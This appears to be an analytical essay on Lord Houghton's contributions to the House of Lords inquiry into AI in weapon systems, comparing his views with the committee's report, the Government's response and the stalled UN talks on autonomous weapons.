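Lord Houghton closed the 8 June session with what he called a naughty question. He asked whether, if software was going to matter more than hardware, the British defence industry was too dominated by big contractors that live off the "glacial replacement of generational platforms". Sedwill, who sat on the board of BAE Systems, joked that if he answered, either the Lords would reprimand him or BAE would sack him. He then said it was a fair point, and that big contractors should not be able to suppress better software from smaller firms. Lord Houghton had interests on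 both sides, since he advised both Thales and smaller software companies.

### Question 182

On 7 September, Lord Houghton asked the Ministry of Defence's witnesses at the AI in Weapons Systems Committee what the best overall framework would be. The witnesses were James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement; Paul Lincoln, the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary; and Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes, deputy commander of Strategic Command. Lord Houghton had also spoken about regulation in the House in July.

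Houghton described the existing system of regulation as layered, with international conventions at the top and national regulation below them. Article 36 reviews and similar checks determine which weapons may enter service. On the battlefield, commanders apply operational rules, including whatever human control the weapon needs. Houghton gathered from what Cartlidge had already said that the ministry planned to leave this system much as it was.

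Lord Houghton thought that Article 36 reviews might have to change for weapons that start to learn only after deployment, since some technical witnesses had said that nobody could simulate everything such systems might do. He also hoped that the battlefield rules would not be too tight. He said that the greatest benefit must come from using these systems "at the maximum risk of what this technology offers you". He feared that Britain would be scared of the technology while its opponents, many of them non-state groups, would not care. He asked whether the ministry could recommend some leeway in the rules.

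Cartlidge called this an excellent question but did not name any rule he would change. He said that Britain must not naively restrain itself but must also stay within international law, as it had while developing its nuclear deterrent. He added that it was not a minister's role to suggest recommendations to a committee. Lord Lisvane hinted that committees like to know "which doors might be ajar", and Cartlidge replied by citing the ministry's ethical duty to defend the country.

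Lincoln said that IHL already balances necessity against proportionality and humanity. He also quoted the ministry's principle that its AI must be reliable and perform within acceptable limits, which is, if anything, a reason not to use it at maximum risk. Copinger-Symes said that soldiers learn about law and ethics from their first day of training, and that IHL "does not ask us to lose". He wanted the forces to buy equipment at home in the same experimental spirit as they run operations, where they learn lessons after every mission. This was the closest in spirit to what Lord Houghton wanted, but Copinger-Symes did not say which rules could be relaxed.

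The witnesses had dealt better with learning weapons earlier in the session, when the Bishop of Coventry asked about them. Lincoln said that if a weapon taught itself to do something substantially different, the ministry would have to put it through the Article 36 process again. Copinger-Symes said the ministry was looking at how to make such checks in the field but was "probably not there yet". Neither could say how long a review takes, but officials said in a note that an urgent one could be very quick and a complex one far slower. A weapon might therefore change again before the lawyers had finished reviewing the previous change.

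Lord Houghton's own views were also hard to reconcile. In June he wanted to exclude any weapon whose output nobody could predict, but in September he wanted to leave room for weapons that might learn unforeseen things after deployment. Deverell had described a possible way around this, in which the forces retrain the software on new data and issue frequent updates. If they test each update first, the weapon can improve and its commander will still know what it is likely to do.

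His claim about maximum risk seems only partly right. Autonomy probably does help most in dangerous conditions, such as when jamming has cut the link to a swarm, but the least predictable weapons are not necessarily the most useful. Copinger-Symes had said that troops will not use equipment they do not trust. Van Benthem had argued in June that states want reliable systems for the sake of their own soldiers, so national restrictions might be less of a disadvantage than people feared. Deverell said that strict rules were not the main thing holding Britain back. He said that the ministry had almost no AI in service, and blamed the difficulty of changing a large organisation, aversion to risk, reliance on familiar contractors and poor procurement.

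Cartlidge may also have seen little need for more leeway because the ministry's policy already allowed a good deal. He said Phalanx was not fully autonomous because it operates only if a person decides to switch it on. Lord Fairfax later asked whether a human decision to release a swarm of defensive drones would likewise be enough. Cartlidge thought it arguably could be, if the designers had set tight limits and the drones were not fully autonomous. Lord Fairfax said the drones would be fully autonomous once released, and Lincoln returned to the limits in their design.

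This closely resembled Lord Houghton's idea of authorising autonomy, but he had already left. Lord Lisvane had apologised for Lord Houghton's and Lord Browne's absence, explaining that the session clashed with a debate on the armed forces in the Chamber.

### The visit to Northwood

Lord Houghton had begun Question 182 by thanking Lincoln for helping to arrange a visit to the Permanent Joint Headquarters, which Houghton had once run as Chief of Joint Operations. He hoped members would learn there how the forces regulate the battlefield and use AI in operations. Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords on 19 April 2024 that the military had hosted the committee at the headquarters in Northwood, and that members had "learned a huge amount".

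The AI in Weapon Systems Committee (2023) published clerks' notes on its visits to Cambridge and Scotland, but its list of publications has none for its visit to Northwood. Lord Houghton later said that military professionals had confirmed the committee's understanding of the rules of the battlefield. He may have been referring to the Northwood visit, but without a published note, outsiders cannot check what the officers told members.

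## What did he conclude, and how far did the report agree?

Lord Houghton concluded that Britain should go ahead with AI in weapons, but cautiously and under rules that keep a human responsible. In its report, the committee took much the same view of human control, but went further than he had on a definition of autonomous weapons, an international agreement and nuclear command. By the time the House debated the report in April 2024, he was mainly worried that the Government would be too cautious.

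### The speech of 24 July 2023

Six weeks before the committee questioned the Ministry of Defence, Lord Houghton spoke in a Lords debate on advanced AI. He said he was giving a "purely personal and military perspective", because the committee was still some way from its conclusions. He thought much of the expert evidence was conflicting or short of facts, especially the evidence on the technology, which mostly concerned future risks.

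He then said that AI brought as many benefits to modern warfare as risks. He listed greater precision, less collateral damage, faster action, fewer casualties, less human frailty and stronger deterrence. He accepted that there were significant risks but did not list them. Comparing the number of benefits and risks does not settle much, because one error that starts a war could outweigh many precise strikes. Several of the benefits are also predictions, so his complaint about thin evidence applies to them too. The committee was more guarded. In a passage that Drone Wars UK quoted, it concluded that "determining the net effect of AWS is difficult".

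He said the sensible policy was to proceed but with caution. He had already put the phrase to witnesses in June, and four months after this speech the committee used it as the title of its report. He may not have chosen the title himself, since he told the House in April 2024 that he had forgotten whether Lord Lisvane imposed it or the whole committee agreed on it.

He wanted regulation at three levels. Governments would keep pursuing international agreement, or stronger treaty obligations, to prevent the misuse of AI in lethal weapons. A national framework would control research, development, trials and testing, and determine when a weapon was ready for operations. On the battlefield, the forces would need better rules on how much human control each level of autonomy required, so that someone remained accountable and the weapon's use complied with IHL. This would take sophisticated training,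 but he thought none of it "insurmountable".

He also said, "without fear of contradiction", that no commander, and certainly no British one, would want responsibility for a weapon whose autonomous judgments were beyond human control or comprehension. He is probably right about what commanders would prefer, since they would have to answer for something nobody could explain, but in war they might have no choice. Earl Attlee, a Conservative peer who had not sat on the committee, gave the example of Ukraine in the April 2024 debate (Hansard, reproduced in Parallel Parliament, 2024). He said that each side jams the other's drones, so an army fighting for survival would have to use a drone that could find and attack targets by itself, or risk losing the war.

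### What the committee agreed and what ministers accepted

The committee reported on 1 December 2023, and the UK Government replied on 21 February 2024. *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) reproduces all 36 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations with ministers' answers.

Lord Houghton and the committee agreed most about human control. The committee wanted it at every stage of a weapon's life, from design to deployment, and especially in selecting and attacking targets. It said accountability cannot pass to machines, and that operators need enough training to understand a weapon's limits and override it. Lord Houghton had made similar points but most emphasised the moment of release. The committee also wanted ministers to compare autonomous weapons with fallible human-operated ones, a comparison he had often put to witnesses.

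The committee accepted that it might be impossible to test a weapon against every possible scenario. It wanted weapons to enter service only if they were reliable and predictable enough for their context. This standard is looser than the one Lord Houghton proposed in June, which would have excluded any weapon whose output people could not understand or predict.

These similarities do not show that he persuaded his colleagues. Several witnesses had said much the same about training and testing, and the ministry's policy already required human involvement. The best evidence of his influence is his own remark in July that he had "just about managed to convince" some members that the use of lethal force was already highly regulated. Lord Clement-Jones agreed in April that the inquiry had been "quite a journey for many of us". This suggests that members changed their minds, but he did not say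 who had persuaded them.

Ministers accepted most of what the committee said about human control. Like Lord Houghton, they contrasted a ship with a town, saying that a battle at sea or a fast air defence system might justify more autonomy than a complex urban area.

Lord Houghton had raised the issue of weapons that keep learning after deployment with the Ministry of Defence in September. The committee wanted ministers to show Parliament that Article 36 reviews could deal with such weapons, and to set thresholds for a new review. The Government said that a material change to a weapon would call for a new review, but did not say how much change was material.

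The committee went well beyond Lord Houghton by proposing definitions. It proposed to call a weapon "fully" autonomous if, once activated, it can find, choose and attack targets with lethal force without further action by its operator, and "partially" autonomous if it has varying degrees of autonomy in such functions. Lord Houghton had called definitions in this subject elusive and did not ask for one in either speech.

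The committee's wording would have made it harder for Britain to say it had no fully autonomous weapons. Its test covers what a weapon does after activation, so James Cartlidge could no longer have argued that the Phalanx gun falls outside it because a person decides to switch it on. Ministers might still have argued that a gun shooting down missiles is not using lethal force.

The Government refused to adopt any definition. Ministers added to the reasons the ministry had given the inquiry, saying that people in the debate tended to treat any official definition as the starting point for a ban, which would threaten British defence interests. They also objected that a definition based on what a system could do might cover a system whose controls stop it from ever acting autonomously.

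The second objection is a fair criticism of the committee's wording. The first is weaker, because a government can define a class of weapons without agreeing to ban it, and the committee wanted to prohibit only weapons that could not comply with IHL. Drone Wars UK's *Proceed in Harmony* (2024) argued that fear of a treaty was the real reason for the refusal.

The committee called for swift agreement on "an effective international instrument" on lethal autonomous weapon systems. Drone Wars UK took this as unequivocal support for a treaty, but the committee's summary left open whether the instrument should be legally binding. Lord Houghton had supported international agreement in July, but without the same urgency, and his membership of the committee does not prove that he came to share that urgency. Lord Hamilton, for example, had also signed up to the report, yet he told the House that he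 supported this part less than perhaps he should, and was "absolutely certain that nothing whatever is going to happen".

Ministers thought international humanitarian law was enough. The Earl of Minto, the defence minister who answered the April debate, said a swift agreement would be "a gift to our adversaries", because states that ignore the law could use a definition to constrain those that obey it. Lord Houghton had similarly warned in July that enemies might use "devious means" to make Britain give up the benefits of AI.

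He did not discuss nuclear weapons in either speech. The committee wanted Britain to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Its members feared that AI would leave leaders less time to decide, that an enemy might hack the AI or corrupt its training data, and that people might mistake its statistical correlations for facts. Ministers promised only to keep human political control of British nuclear weapons, whatever use they made of AI. This is a much weaker safeguard, since a prime minister could make the final decision based on a false warning from an AI system.

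The committee shared Lord Houghton's dissatisfaction with procurement. It proposed that an independent group of experienced executives overhaul the way the ministry buys AI, and noted that the ministry offered salaries about half those of commercial firms. Ministers pointed to Commercial X, a team they had created to buy faster and work more with smaller suppliers, and said they would consider bringing in outside experts.

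The committee gave public consent much more attention than he did. It wanted ministers to win democratic endorsement for autonomous weapons by informing the public and giving Parliament a larger role. Ministers answered that they do not usually consult the general public on defence, though by April they had published the minutes of their ethics panel.

The Government ended its reply by saying the committee's message of caution "mirrors the MOD's approach to AI adoption". Lord Lisvane gave the reply "two cheers", while Lord Mitchell called it tepid and sometimes wrong. Ministers accepted many of the committee's principles but offered outsiders few ways to check whether the armed forces were following them. They would not define the weapons, and they gave no date for publishing what the ministry spends on AI.

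### Six personal observations

Lord Houghton spoke briefly in the debate on 19 April 2024. He praised Lord Lisvane's opening speech, then made half a dozen comments on the inquiry, which he described as "not the committee's view but a personal one". His speech is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems Committee Report* (2024).

He began by criticising many of the expert witnesses as too negative. He called some "technical doom-mongers" and said others "seemed to earn their living" by turning a practical problem of battlefield management into a hugely complicated ethical one. Lord Hamilton had complained earlier in the debate that the committee heard from too many campaigners against killer robots. By contrast, Lord Browne, who spoke just before Lord Houghton, said that the experts' testimony deserved concerted attention from ministers, and cited Stuart Russell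 and Mariarosaria Taddeo on the harm done by the lack of a definition.

Lord Houghton's criticism was unfair to some of the witnesses. Laura Nolan, for example, was addressing battlefield management when she warned that people are bad at supervising machines that are usually right. The way witnesses earn their living also doesn't show that they are wrong. Lord Houghton himself advised companies in the industry, and he would presumably want his own arguments judged on their merits.

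His second comment was that the technical experts disagreed widely about risks and timescales, particularly about whether killer robots might develop autonomy by themselves. Members never quite lost the feeling that there was "some killer fact" they did not know, so he thought the subject would need continuing attention. To show how quickly the report had dated, Lord Mitchell pointed out that Nvidia, which designs AI chips, had only a footnote in it but by April was the third most valuable company on the American stock market. He had pushed for a formal way to keep the report up to date, and said the Government ignored the request.

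Drone Wars UK had written more bluntly that some members seemed to have difficulty with the technical concepts. It gave no names or examples, though Lord Houghton's confusion in June about the categories of AI would be one. Baroness Hodgson told the House that better-informed members had been patient with people like her. Drone Wars UK also said that a committee drawn from the establishment was never likely to oppose new AI weapons. This seems right, but the committee still challenged ministers on the definition, international law and transparency, and the group praised its inquiry as thorough.

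Lord Houghton also said that the committee's members had been converted to the view that "more civilised societies" already regulate lethal force remarkably well, in contrast to financial services. He said they had also come to see that humans will nearly always be the deciding factor where an ethical or legal constraint applies. He thought the need to preserve human agency was perhaps the committee's most important finding.

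Other speakers gave an example that makes this less reassuring. Baroness Hodgson cited reports that Israeli forces in Gaza had used an AI system called Lavender to identify thousands of targets and had spent about 20 seconds considering each one. If the reports are accurate, a human still formally made each decision but hardly had time to judge whether the system was right.

The wars in Ukraine and Gaza had also made him anxious not to deny British forces the benefits of what he called "ethical autonomy". He said that Britain would be "mad not to proceed", even though regulation would constrain it in ways that would not trouble many potential enemies. He joked that the committee's staff would never have allowed the title "proceed with reckless abandon", and asked the minister to promise that undue caution would not hold back progress. He said that defence was impoverished and so had to be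 clever and technically ambitious.

Lord Stevens of Birmingham, who had not been on the committee, went further and wanted the Royal Navy to "continue to proceed with speed". Baroness Hodgson thought the mantra had to be "proceed with caution". Minto praised the committee's advice to be cautious and also promised to preserve Britain's strategic edge, so both sides could find some support in his answer.

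### Did he change his mind?

Computer Weekly's *Lords split over UK government approach to autonomous weapons* placed Lord Houghton among the peers who wanted less caution. That description fits his April speech, but in July he had spent more time on how to regulate these weapons.

The two speeches are compatible. In both, he wanted Britain to use AI under human control and warned that its enemies would not hold back. But in July he said the challenge was to reduce the risks and asked for better battlefield rules, while in April he proposed no new rules and described the battlefield as already well regulated. The occasion may explain some of the difference, since by April the committee had published detailed recommendations under a title that urged caution.

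However, he did not explain what undue caution would look like. He did not name any weapon it had delayed or any rule he would relax, so Minto could agree with him without changing anything.

### The grey zone

Lord Houghton ended both speeches by discussing the grey zone, the area below the threshold of formal war. In July he said that the true dangers of AI lay there, where hostile states could use social media and internet-connected devices to radicalise people, spread falsehoods, disrupt national life and destroy the democratic process. He said that regulating autonomous weapons was "relatively straightforward" by comparison. In April he called grey-zone uses of AI "far less regulated and far more existentially threatening to our way of life".

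He was probably right that the grey zone is harder to regulate. Ministers can write rules for British commanders, train them and punish those who disobey, but they have no such authority over a foreign state that spreads disinformation, and that state will usually deny responsibility. This does not show that the grey zone is more dangerous, and he gave little evidence for that claim in either speech. The committee made no recommendation specifically on disinformation. Baroness Hodgson said that members had confined themselves to lethal weapons because time was limited, though she too wondered what counts as a weapon today.

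The argument came up again in Parliament in September 2025, at a meeting of an informal group of MPs and peers that Lord Clement-Jones co-chaired. According to APPG AI's *AI in Military and Defence* (2025), the Polish digital affairs minister Dariusz Standerski said algorithmic influence over populations was a greater threat than cyberattacks or drones. He said Poland had disrupted a Russian operation to recruit Polish speakers at €5,000 each to spread stories against Ukraine and Europe. The group, whose findings are not government policy, also treated the grey zone as a central problem for defence.

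### Britain and the UN talks since 2024

Minto was speaking for a Conservative government that lost office in July 2024. Baroness Anderson, who had briefly sat on the committee, responded for Labour in the April debate. She wanted Britain and its main allies to agree broadly on what an autonomous weapon is, and suggested an agreed framework if ministers would not accept a definition. It is unclear whether Labour ministers have since adopted either idea, so Minto's speech is still a useful but dated guide to British policy on a treaty.

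It is also uncertain whether Lord Houghton spoke on the subject at all in 2025 or 2026. In the first half of 2026, his Parallel Parliament page listed the July 2023 speech as his only one in debates involving the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. That list does not cover defence debates, where he would be more likely to raise the subject.

The UN talks have made little progress. Ministers told the committee that the expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons was the best place to discuss autonomous weapons. The committee found this surprising because the group had achieved nothing substantive in the previous year. In November 2023, Britain joined the other parties in telling the group to draft elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. By September 2026, more than 70 states supported that work as a basis for negotiations,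 according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

The parties met in Geneva on 16 November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating. Løvold (2026) reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. But the convention works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. The United States and Russia weakened the text, and in the early hours of 21 November Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling whether it would be binding. Løvold, who supports legal rules, did not report what Britain argued for.

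Lord Hamilton predicted that nothing would happen, and so far he has been nearly right. Lord Houghton described regulation as relatively straightforward, which looks optimistic where it depends on international agreement. For now, regulation will have to rely more on national testing and battlefield rules.

Lord Houghton's position is close to some of what supporters of a treaty want. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Lord Houghton had proposed a similar limit for British forces in June 2023. But Türk also wanted to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, which Lord Houghton's proposal did not rule out.
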